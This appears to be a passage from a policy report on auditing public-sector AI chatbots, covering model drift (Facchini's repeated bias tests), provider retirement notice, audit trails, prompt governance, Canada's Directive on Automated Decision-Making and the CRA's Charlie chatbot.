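DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because most test complaints failed to reach the agency. Enforcement may have become tougher since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026)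 predicts more aggressive action from DCWP in general under Sam Levine, who became commissioner after the audit.

A mandate for public chatbots could avoid several of these faults. A chatbot on a city website is visible to everyone, so a rule can cover every public-facing service regardless of how much weight anyone gives its output. One office can publish all the audits together, which Local Law 144 does not require. That office also needs staff who can check an auditor's calculations, and a pass mark so that a bad result has a consequence. New York's new algorithmic accountability office could write all of this into its standards.

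### The same audit, a year later

Even a good audit describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. Facchini studied how long audit results stay accurate by asking language models to act as venture capital investors. Each model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer.

The first two rounds used a single pitch, for a language-learning app, and varied only the founder. The 36 invented names were divided between men and women and among six ethnic or national origins. Each name appeared with six universities, an elite one and a less prestigious one from each of three countries (Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged the resulting 216 profiles 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

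On 14 September 2025, Facchini tested four models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second round, exactly a year later, covered the one original model still available under its old name, the four providers' newer models, and a model from a fifth provider, Anthropic. The third round, in October 2026, tested six models on six different pitches. The total was 248,400 calls.

Founders from elite universities almost always did better. On the original pitch, the advantage appeared in all 16 model tests. Across the six pitches, it appeared in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch and was statistically significant in 33. The other three combinations all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no advantage on one pitch. Facchini does not call the advantage unfair, since an investor might have a reason to value a degree. The advantage served as a large, stable effect that an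 auditor could measure again.

The size of the advantage was less stable. The one surviving model, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that is meant to stay the same, offered elite founders €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Facchini mostly reports such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On that scale, the advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and a small advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero.

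GPT-4.1 probably changed over the year, but it is hard to say which of the measured effects changed. The fall in the elite advantage is significant if each of the 5,400 calls counts as a separate observation (p = 0.029). But calls about the same founder resemble one another, and the fall is not significant in a stricter test that treats the 36 names as the units (p = 0.585 after correction for multiple tests). When Facchini tested all nine effects together in the stricter way, the overall pattern did differ between the two years (p = 0.005). A repeat five weeks after the second round gave an elite advantage of 0.38, almost the same as before.

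Other models changed more. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by two thirds. Similarly, an audit that measured only the accuracy of a chatbot's answers could find no difference between two groups even if the chatbot declined to answer one of them more often.

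Some models also varied over much shorter periods. Between September and October 2026, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the version label on its responses stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of one run. Facchini repeated each test only once and so can't distinguish a lasting change in Claude from its ordinary variation.

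### Two kinds of drift

Version drift is one of two ways Facchini identifies in which a provider can make an audit out of date. The model stays the same, but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering the safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year, which can affect the output of an unchanged model. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic reintroduced its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter but the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

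Product drift happens when the provider replaces or removes the model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a list of changes on its website. An auditor can't tell from the answers alone which kind of drift has occurred. Version drift is the more likely explanation for GPT-4.1, but an unannounced replacement would look the same.

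Three of the four models tested in 2025 were no longer available for a second test. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Facchini had accessed DeepSeek-V3.1 through the hosting company Together AI, which had since withdrawn it from the access path used in the study. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice given for a model in the study |
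|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3½ months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet; the model stays until at least September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date is recorded |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice that their own documentation describes. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons but gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a notice period in days or a stable model, and the companies can edit their documentation at any time. These were public terms, so a large government customer may have negotiated better ones.

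From this, Facchini develops a theory of evidence anchoring. An audit remains useful only if it describes something that lasts and the organisation accountable for the system also controls changes to it. The preference for elite founders lasted because many models share it, probably as a result of similar training data. But each audit described one model, and the provider decided how long that model would exist. Facchini proposes that auditors test a whole class of models, including each new one, or that providers give customers enough notice, stable versions and labels to know which model an audit describes.

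The theory fits the data, but Facchini developed it after seeing the results of the first two rounds, so those rounds don't test it independently. The first round also has no record of which model answered each call. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 was used in 2025 is the saved code that requested it.

### From venture capital to voucher questions

The figures in this study should not be applied to public information services. The models had no system prompt or official pages to work from, and they had to pick a sum of money with no right answer. A chatbot like GOV.UK Chat gets passages to summarise, which leaves less room for the model's preferences. People asking about a housing voucher also rarely mention their university.

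The findings about retirement and notice do carry over, because providers apply the same terms for every use of a model. A city that tested a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash in September 2025 would have needed a new model by June 2026, whatever the test found. Version drift could also affect a public service in ways that an investment task would not reveal. For instance, a stricter safety filter might lead a court's assistant to refuse messages about domestic violence that it used to handle well.

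Evidence on how much models drift in other tasks is mixed. Facchini cites one study that found large changes in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions between March and June 2023, and another that found GPT-3.5's answers on managerial decisions were largely consistent between versions. An institution can't know which pattern its service will follow, but it can test for drift more easily than an investor could, because many of the public's questions have a correct answer.

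Testing a whole class of models is less useful here, because whether a particular chatbot answers the voucher question correctly also depends on the institution's pages and prompt. Such testing might still show that most models give worse answers to people who write in a dialect, which would be useful to know before choosing a model.

### A fixed test, repeated

Monitoring should start with a fixed set of questions, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the service. A housing agency with 300 questions whose answers are known, for example, should run the whole set several times in the week of the launch, when nothing is changing, to learn how much the score varies without any change to the service. Facchini's five-week repeats served this purpose, but one repeat per model was too few.

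Suppose the chatbot got 285 questions right at launch and gets 276 right three months later. As with the rewritten library questions, only the questions whose results differ matter. If 15 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The agency should run the test again before it blames the provider. It should not wait for a second test, though, if in one of the 15 new errors the chatbot tells landlords that they may refuse vouchers. A few questions of that kind need a separate threshold of zero errors.

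Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the agency runs a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), and staff will soon learn to ignore them. If it repeats each failed test immediately and acts only when the second run also fails, it can expect one false alarm about every eight years (52 × 0.05² = 0.13 a year), provided the two runs vary independently. It will then miss some small declines, which a larger test every few months could detect.

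Running 300 test questions costs $1.65 at the 11 cents per 20 questions that Alaska's court system paid in one set-up. Marking the answers costs about €3,000 at the Icelandic reviewers' rate of €10 per answer. The agency could have a second language model mark the weekly runs and ask housing specialists to mark a full run every quarter. The specialists should also check a sample of the second model's marks, because its provider can change that model too.

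It also helps to run the test in two ways, once with the chatbot searching the live index as usual and once with the agency giving the model the same saved passages every time the test is repeated. If both scores fall, the model, the prompt or a filter has probably changed. If only the live-search score falls, the problem is more likely to be in the search or the pages. The test should also include the paired questions from the fairness audit.

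The answer key must also be kept up to date. Each question should have a named official who confirms the answer on a set date and whenever the law changes. Otherwise, a chatbot would lose marks for correctly following New York's November 2026 ruling on vouchers.

### Version records and triggers

For every answer, the institution should record the model it requested, the model the provider reported using, and the versions of the prompt, index and filters. Facchini also recommends keeping the test under version control, including its exact wording and marking rules. The researcher could rule out a change in the prompt between 2025 and 2026 only because files from both dates survived and were identical.

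A version label is necessary, but Claude's results changed while its label stayed the same, which suggests that a label is not enough. The institution therefore needs to test on a schedule to catch unannounced changes, and to run extra tests whenever it learns of a change.

| Change | How staff find out | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider plans to retire or redirect the model | A named employee reads the provider's notices every week | Test the replacement in full before switching |
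| The version label changes | Automatic alert | Rerun the test the same day |
| The model changes without notice | Weekly test | Repeat a failed test, then suspend the affected topics if it fails again |
| The institution edits the prompt, filters or index | Its own release record | Test before the edit goes live |
| The law changes | The official responsible for the page | Correct the page and the answer key, then retest the topic |
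| Staff confirm a wrong answer that could cause serious harm | Complaints and weekly samples of conversations | Suspend the topic at once |

Somebody on duty must have the authority to suspend a topic without calling a meeting. The service also needs a replacement to show, such as links to the official pages and a phone number. The usual remedy when new software fails is to go back to the previous version, but that may be impossible if the provider has retired the previous model.

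### An audit trail

If a tenant complains in December about an answer given in August, the institution needs records to investigate the complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that these records are usually scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails. It proposes a single chronological record of technical events, such as a new prompt, and human decisions, such as who approved the prompt and on what conditions. The record also includes who waived any normal check, why and for how long.

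The trail must also make tampering visible. In the researchers' design, each entry ends with a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If an official later edits the August entry, anyone who recalculates the codes will find a mismatch. But a person who controls the whole file could recalculate every later code, or delete the most recent entries without breaking the chain. The researchers therefore suggest lodging evidence of the record with an outside service. A city agency could simply send the latest code to the city's auditor every evening.

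Ojewale and colleagues also describe a rule under which no deployment may appear in the trail without an earlier approval. If the agency builds this rule into the software that publishes changes, a new prompt can't go live until the responsible person approves it. The software would then enforce the approval requirement at launch and each time the service changes.

The researchers have built a small open-source version that works with common tools, but they demonstrated it on example code, not in a working public service. They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but does not prove what caused a wrong answer. To protect privacy, they suggest storing only codes or edited summaries of conversations in the trail and keeping the full text elsewhere under tighter control. A public institution needs that full text for a time because, although a code can confirm that a tenant's screenshot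 is genuine, nobody can use the code to recover what the chatbot said if the tenant kept no screenshot.

### Who may change the prompt

The institution can also cause drift. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, argues that a public body's standing instructions to a model amount to a layer of policy, although staff and contractors often share them without review. He proposes keeping them in a shared repository that records each version's number, author and stated purpose, along with the discussion behind each change.

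The repository can operate under three sets of rules. In the open state, any registered contributor may propose a prompt, and moderators remove only spam and unsafe material. In the curated state, a reviewer must approve each prompt against a published checklist. In the veto-enabled state, designated organisations, such as disability groups, can also block a prompt until a time-limited review accepts, changes or rejects it.

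Mushkani tested how a model's recommendations vary with who writes its prompt, using a shared collection of 443 prompts by community groups and urban practitioners in a large North American city. One model judged the same 50 short cases about streets and public spaces with each prompt tested, such as whether to favour car traffic or cyclists. It recommended a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the shared collection. The experiment used only one model and one single-author prompt, so the size of the difference doesn't generalise, but the result illustrates that whoever writes the prompt can change what the public reads.

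In the pilot, harmful outputs also took 30.5 hours to fix in the open state and 5.6 hours in the veto-enabled state. The incidents were invented and the workflow was assumed, so these figures are not evidence that a real agency would respond faster with a veto.

A full community process seems excessive for a chatbot that explains how to renew a driving licence. It makes more sense when the prompt involves a choice of values, such as whether a housing chatbot should mention free legal help whenever a tenant describes a dispute. For ordinary edits, a version number, a second reader and a run of the fixed test would prevent most accidents. Tenant organisations could have a right to object to other edits, with a deadline for the agency to answer.

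Publishing prompts lets outsiders criticise them, but it may also help people who want to manipulate the chatbot. Mushkani suggests publishing the version history and restricting the text to authorised reviewers where there is a security reason. He also recommends that contracts name the approved version of the prompts, because otherwise a contractor could rewrite them after the institution finishes its tests.

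### What to ask of a provider

The institution should base the notice it requires on how long a new round of tests takes. The Icelandic service's pre-launch review took about eight weeks. Anthropic's 60 days would just cover such a review, with no time to fix anything. Together AI's two to three weeks would not, and three days for a redirect would barely be enough to run the fixed test. Three months, the notice that OpenAI and Mistral gave in practice, would leave about five weeks for corrections.

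A contract should therefore require the provider to give at least three months' notice before retiring a model and to get the institution's consent before redirecting requests to another one. It should also require the provider to identify the exact model in every response and to announce changes to filters and settings. The old and new models should be available side by side long enough for the institution to compare them on the same questions. A provider will want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if the provider reports each fix promptly so that the institution can retest.

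A single library has little hope of negotiating such terms with a large technology company, but a national government or a group of libraries buying together has a better chance. Smaller institutions can still compare standard terms before choosing a provider, and should plan for the length of notice that providers have actually given.

Good notice terms don't guarantee that a model will always be available. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. An institution that depends on one model should have a second that has already passed its tests, or be ready to run without a chatbot for a few weeks.

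### Running the model in-house

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An institution that runs such a model on its own machines decides when to change it, so no provider can retire it or alter its filters. For this reason, Facchini excludes self-hosted models from the theory's warning and says the classic audit works for them. Self-hosting also keeps the public's questions off the provider's computers.

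Open weights don't give an institution this control if another company runs the model. Together AI could still withdraw DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, from the service Facchini was using. But a customer can then download the same weights and move them to another host, which is impossible with a closed model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The customer would still have to retest, because different software and settings can change the answers.

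For a small service, the main drawback of a dedicated server is cost, because the server costs money all day, while a provider charges for each question. If a suitable machine rented for $2 an hour, it would cost $17,520 a year. At Alaska's price of about half a cent per question, that would buy roughly 3.2 million answers, or 8,700 a day. MyCity received about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025, and GOV.UK Chat received about 300 a day in its first weeks. The rental price is only an illustration, and a more capable model would cost more per question either way, but both services are far below the volume at which a dedicated server would be cheaper.

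Staff would probably cost more than the machine. Someone has to install security updates, restore the service when it fails at night, and maintain filters that a provider would otherwise supply. Alaska's court team already struggled to find time to mark 91 answers. Several institutions could spread these costs by sharing one installation, provided they agreed on when to change the model.

An institution that freezes its model to keep an audit valid also gives up the gains from newer models. GOV.UK Chat, for example, became more accurate partly because GDS moved to better models. Users may also discover ways around the old model's safeguards, which the institution would have to fix itself. It will eventually want to upgrade and will then need a new audit, just as a provider's customer would, but unlike that customer it can finish the audit before it switches.

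For a library with a few dozen questions a day, a provider-served model with a weekly test is probably the better choice. Self-hosting makes more sense for a national service or a group of courts, where a wrong answer can have serious consequences and many users share the expense. An institution between these two cases could use a provider's model every day and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve. It would have to retest the reserve model whenever it changed the prompt or the index, but it would need to rent a machine only for those tests and for emergencies.

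## Canada's scored impact assessment and the tax agency's chatbot

Repeated tests and fairness audits take staff time, and a chatbot that lists office hours needs fewer of them than one that helps decide who gets a pension. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to sort automated systems into four levels of risk, and the level determines what a department must do before launch. But the rules don't cover the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, which correctly answered two of the six questions the Auditor General asked it in 2025.

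### The Directive and its questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision, such as whether to grant a permit or pay a benefit, affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat is the department that supports the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. The Directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

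Before launching such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department has taken to reduce it. The department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, because the finished system may differ from the plan. It must publish the second set of answers and review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

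Each answer earns points. The risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation questions to at most 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can take 15% off the raw score. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the rule works like this:

current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is 61 or less

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 62 or more

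The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above.

The next table shows how the main duties grow with the level in the Directive's 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert from Level II and at least two at Level IV, with a published review or summary |
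| Notice to the public | None | A plain-language notice in every service channel from Level II, with published documentation about the system from Level III |
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results on a website | An explanation to each person who is refused a benefit or service |
| Human involvement | None required | From Level III, a person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation from Level II, courses from Level III, recurring courses at Level IV |
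| Approval to operate | None | The department's most senior official at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV |

At every level, a department must also consult its lawyers, test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must keep the right to test a vendor's software for an audit or investigation, a right that would be hard to negotiate with the provider of a closed model.

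The approvals at Levels III and IV are true prerequisites because a named person or body can refuse them. At Level IV, that body is outside the department that wants the system. At Levels I and II, the 2023 text does not assign anyone to approve the launch.

### Scoring a benefits chatbot

Suppose a department builds a chatbot for people applying for a housing benefit. It asks about their income and household, tells them whether they seem to qualify, and sends an officer a recommendation. The Directive applies because of that recommendation. The table below shows the real maximum scores alongside invented scores for the department.

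| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | The chatbot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 84 |

The department also earns 61 mitigation points, just too few for the deduction, so the chatbot's current score is 84. That is 49.7% of the maximum, which puts the chatbot at Level II.

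A colleague then points out that a wrong refusal would be harder to reverse than the team had assumed in one of its answers, because a family that loses its flat in the meantime can't get it back. If the corrected answer adds three points, the score rises to 87, or 51.5%, and the chatbot moves to Level III. At that level, an officer must make every final decision, and the department's most senior official must approve the launch.

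The team could add a safeguard worth one point, which would bring its mitigation score to 62. The deduction would then cut 87 to about 74, or 43.8%, and return the chatbot to Level II. That one point would remove the requirements for an officer to make the final decision and for senior approval, although a wrong refusal would be as hard to reverse as before. Any scale with cut-offs produces some odd results near them, and this one also has a cut-off for mitigation. The same deduction can move a system with a raw score as high as 88% from Level IV to Level III, so that it no longer needs Treasury Board approval.

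The treatment of missing answers is a more serious flaw. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. If the housing team didn't know how reversible a wrong refusal was, it would choose the lowest-scoring answer and stay at Level II. A department that uses a provider-served model will have many such gaps, since it may not know what data the provider trained the model on. An unknown risk should get the highest score until someone finds the answer.

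Departments also score themselves. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* lists Canada's process among several that rely on self-assessment. Publication lets outsiders object, and peer review should catch more mistakes. The Government of Canada (2025) explains in its guide to peer review that reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system. But peer review is required only from Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

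Some systems that matter to many people score at Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work show a raw score of 30 and no deduction, based on an older version of the questionnaire. The system needed no peer review or public notice. That result may well be right, but nobody outside the department had to check it.

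### The 2025 amendments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat must review the Directive every two years, and it amended the Directive in June 2025. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives the reasons for the changes it proposed, the first of which was to check whether departments were complying at all. The review proposed that the senior official in charge of a programme approve the impact assessment before publication. Before launch, the same official would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview.

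The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the proposed wording beside the 2023 text, which required tests for unintended bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. The draft added accuracy and human rights to these tests. It also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, and to use those records to correct faults.

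These changes would bring the Directive closer to the monitoring that a chatbot needs. The current guide to the questionnaire includes the duty to approve the assessment, and *Policy Summer Reading List*, from the advertising trade body IAB Canada, describes monitoring for fairness, bias and human rights as a main element of the amended Directive. But the official who runs the programme gives the approval, as in Western Australia, and the Secretariat receives a summary without having to give permission. The draft also set no minimum level of accuracy.

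When the Treasury Board tightened the Directive in April 2023, it gave existing systems a year to comply and new systems six months. A year is a long time to leave a chatbot giving wrong answers, but it is reasonable for a duty such as peer review, which requires finding an expert.

### A chatbot that only informs

The housing chatbot falls under the Directive because it sends an officer a recommendation. If the department removes only that step, the chatbot may fall outside the Directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action as in scope and one that directs a client to government websites as out of scope.

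Most public-facing services fall somewhere between these examples, because they write answers as well as pointing people to a website. But the Directive defines an administrative decision as one made by an authorised official under legal powers, and a chatbot's answer to a member of the public doesn't meet that definition. On the most natural reading, a chatbot that only gives information is exempt, even when it tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit.

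This gives lighter treatment to the case in which people have less protection. An officer who gets a bad recommendation can compare it with the file and reject it. If a public chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a survivor's pension, she has nobody to check the answer. She may never apply, and then the department has no refusal to explain or complaint to record, and she has no decision to appeal. New York's reporting law, as the city interprets it, does cover such a chatbot.

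A better test for whether the Directive applies would be whether a system writes new text for the public without review. A chatbot differs from a leaflet because no official reads its answers before the public does. There is still a case for Canada's current line. The Directive grew out of administrative law, which is mainly about how officials use their powers. Departments also publish thousands of web pages and leaflets, and few people would want a 106-question assessment for each of them. A rule that covered all information would include even search boxes and automatic emails.

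Exempt systems still have to meet federal rules on privacy, security and information management, and the scope guide suggests that departments consider following the Directive voluntarily. The Secretariat's separate guide on generative AI covers tools that write text. It asks institutions to use these tools fairly, accountably and transparently, protect information, train staff, and tell users when they are dealing with an AI tool. The guide sets out principles but does not make any official responsible for refusing a launch.

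Following the Directive voluntarily would add less than it seems. The questionnaire measures how much harm a decision could do, and an information chatbot makes no decisions, so it would probably score low and need no outside review. The published scoring also sets no minimum accuracy, so two chatbots with the same purpose and data could receive the same impact level even if one was right twice as often.

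The Government of Canada (2025) did measure accuracy for another of its chatbots, AI Answers, which responds to questions on Canada.ca. It reported 95% accuracy on English questions. In one published example, the chatbot explains that people must sign up for direct deposit of Old Age Security, a public pension, separately from the tax agency's payments. A wrong answer there could delay someone's pension, even though no official had made a decision. The screen also has a warning and a link for checking the answer. Canada has two official languages, so such a service needs a pass mark in French as well.

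### Six questions for Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) launched Charlie in February 2020 to answer general questions about tax returns. It was a rule-based chatbot that chose from prepared answers instead of writing new ones. By late 2025 it was on 13 of the agency's web pages and had cost more than $18 million, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), a copy of a newspaper report. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of failures, gives the agency's figures for use as over seven million conversations and 18 million questions, so each question cost about a dollar.

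Charlie was outside the Directive for at least two reasons. The law that set up the agency exempts it, and the chatbot predates April 2020. Charlie's answers probably didn't count as administrative decisions either. Exempt agencies can still adopt the Directive's requirements by agreement with the Secretariat.

The Auditor General of Canada tested Charlie as part of an audit of the agency's call centres. Between February and May 2025, audit staff phoned the centres 167 times with questions that didn't concern a particular taxpayer's file. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the audit report, gives how often the agents' answers were accurate and complete.

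| Who answered | Topic | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Agents | Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Agents | Business taxes | 54% | 31% |
| Charlie | Six questions | 2 of 6 | Answers tended to be brief |
| Other public AI tools | Six questions | 5 of 6 | No figure |

The chatbot figures come from the full audit report. Anthony Housefather, a member of parliament, quoted the report to Auditor General Karen Hogan at a committee hearing. According to openparliament.ca, he asked how the government's specialised tool could be worse than one anyone can use.

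Six questions are too few to answer him. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of two out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%, and five out of six with anything from 36% to almost 100%. The two results also don't clearly differ. Suppose both were tested on the same six questions and differed on only three, all of which the other tools got right and Charlie got wrong. If they were equally good, all three would still favour the same side a quarter of the time.

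The agency itself put Charlie's accuracy at 70%. A chatbot with that accuracy would answer two or fewer of six questions correctly about 7% of the time, so the audit casts doubt on the figure without disproving it. But even the agency's figure showed a problem, since 70% accuracy across all 18 million questions would mean more than five million wrong answers.

The evidence about the agents is stronger. If about a third of the 167 calls concerned individual taxes, the 17% accuracy rate for those calls would have a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the true rate would still be very low. In its notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but called the sample small. It also described all 167 calls as questions from individuals with an accuracy of 17%, which makes its performance look worse than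 the audit does.

The agency said its reviewers had found 94% accuracy across more than 100,000 calls in the previous year. About 80% of calls concern a particular taxpayer's file, and the audit did not test those. The agency applies the 94% only to these calls in one place and to all the calls it reviewed in another. The second version conflicts with the audit, because even if agents had answered every question about a file correctly, and 56% of the general ones, the overall rate would have been 91% (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 56%). Either the 94% leaves out general questions or the agency's reviewers mark more generously than the auditors.

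### The generative version

While the auditors were testing Charlie, the agency was working on a replacement that uses generative AI. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as a pilot in October 2025. The agency planned to expand the new chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November, so it could answer more questions from businesses, trusts and people who represent taxpayers.

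The agency put the new version's accuracy at about 90% before release. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, a summary of press coverage, dates the release to November 2025 and notes that the chatbot's accuracy in real use was still unverified. Without the number of test questions or the marking rules, the 90% can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's equal figure, which counts incomplete answers as failures. Counting them that way could change the agency's result a great deal, because Charlie's answers were short on context and agents' answers on business taxes were accurate 54% of the time but complete only 31% of the time.

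The agency has also tripled the number of source pages. If it ran its test on the original 6,000, the score doesn't cover two thirds of the material the chatbot now uses. The added pages let the chatbot answer more questions, but they also give its search more chances to fetch a page about the wrong kind of taxpayer. The Directive would have required the agency to update its impact assessment for this change of scope.

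The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* describes two roles for its chatbot. On the public website, it answers general tax questions at any hour. Inside a taxpayer's online account, it also explains how to use the account and is the first contact for anyone who wants to chat with an agent. The second role calls for stricter tests because taxpayers go through the chatbot to reach the staff who could correct its mistakes. The agency could reduce the risk of uncorrected mistakes by letting people go straight to an agent.

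### Better than the staff, or good enough?

Hogan noted that Charlie, at 33%, was slightly more accurate than an agent on personal taxes (CJME, 2025). Six questions are too few for that comparison to prove anything about Charlie, but it raises the question of whether a pass mark should require a fixed level of accuracy or only better accuracy than the people the chatbot supplements.

The case for comparing the chatbot with staff starts with the service callers get now. In the year to March 2025, the agency received more than 32 million calls, and just over 10 million reached an agent. Many were repeat calls, and the agency estimates that 16 or 17 million different people call each year. So at best about 60% of callers got through, after an average wait of 31 minutes. If 17% of those who got through with a question about individual taxes received an accurate answer, then only about one in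 ten of the people who called with such a question did. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time, at any hour, would be much better. If a department withheld it until it reached 95%, people would be left with a far worse service in the meantime.

However, outperforming bad service is a very low standard. Charlie might have met it while getting two thirds of its answers wrong. The agency's agents also did badly partly because of how it managed them, with accuracy making up less than 9% of their performance scores. If an institution can launch any chatbot that outperforms its staff, it gains from neglecting their training. The agency has also already promised a higher standard in its Taxpayer Bill of Rights, which gives people a right to complete, accurate, clear and timely information, even when its call centres are struggling.

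Experts told CFJC Today it was risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own employees struggled to give accurate answers. This is persuasive if the agents fail because the official guidance is confusing or out of date, since a chatbot that reads the same guidance will repeat its faults. The audit provides slight evidence that the guidance was not the main problem, because other AI tools got five of the six questions right, presumably from public information. If the agents mostly lacked time or training, a chatbot could help before the agency had fixed either. The agency told members of parliament that it was also looking to AI to help agents give more accurate answers, according to Global News.

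An official chatbot should be compared with the best source that people would realistically use instead, which may be a web search for one topic and an agent for another. Staff are also the wrong comparison for many users, because someone who can't get through on the phone may well ask a general-purpose assistant, which scored higher than Charlie in the audit. An official chatbot that is less accurate than the free alternatives makes people worse off if the government's name persuades them to use it.

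A sensible prerequisite would combine the two standards. As in the comparison suggested for libraries, the agency could put the same 200 questions to its agents, its chatbot and a leading general-purpose assistant, and have specialists mark the answers blind. The chatbot could launch only if it matched the best of the alternatives, reached a fixed minimum score, and made no errors on a short list of questions where a mistake could lose someone a benefit or lead to a large penalty. The auditors' 167 calls took about 139 hours, an average of 50 minutes each, but most of that time was spent waiting. The agency can avoid the wait by putting questions to its staff directly.

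The agency would have to repeat the comparison, because its staff can improve. It promised them more training and planned to revise how it evaluates calls by September 2026. If its agents reached 93% on individual taxes, a chatbot that had stayed at 90% since its launch would become the worse choice.

The fixed minimum will sometimes keep out a chatbot that would have helped, and with staff accuracy at 17%, that is a serious loss. The agency can reduce the loss by applying the test to each topic separately. If the chatbot passes on filing deadlines but fails on the taxation of trusts, it can answer questions about deadlines and refer questions about trusts to an agent, who should then have more time to answer them correctly.

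## US federal minimum practices and the America.gov chatbot

Canada's Directive exempts a chatbot that only gives information, and the US federal rules probably have a similar effect. A US agency must test and assess an AI system before launch if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about the whole federal government. Those requirements probably don't apply to it yet. But the government plans to let people apply for benefits through it in 2027, which should bring it under the rules.

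### The rules of 2024 and 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, sets these rules in numbered memoranda. M-24-10, from March 2024, separated "rights-impacting" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit, from "safety-impacting" AI, such as one that controls a dam. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put minimum safeguards in place for both kinds, or stop using any system that lacked them.

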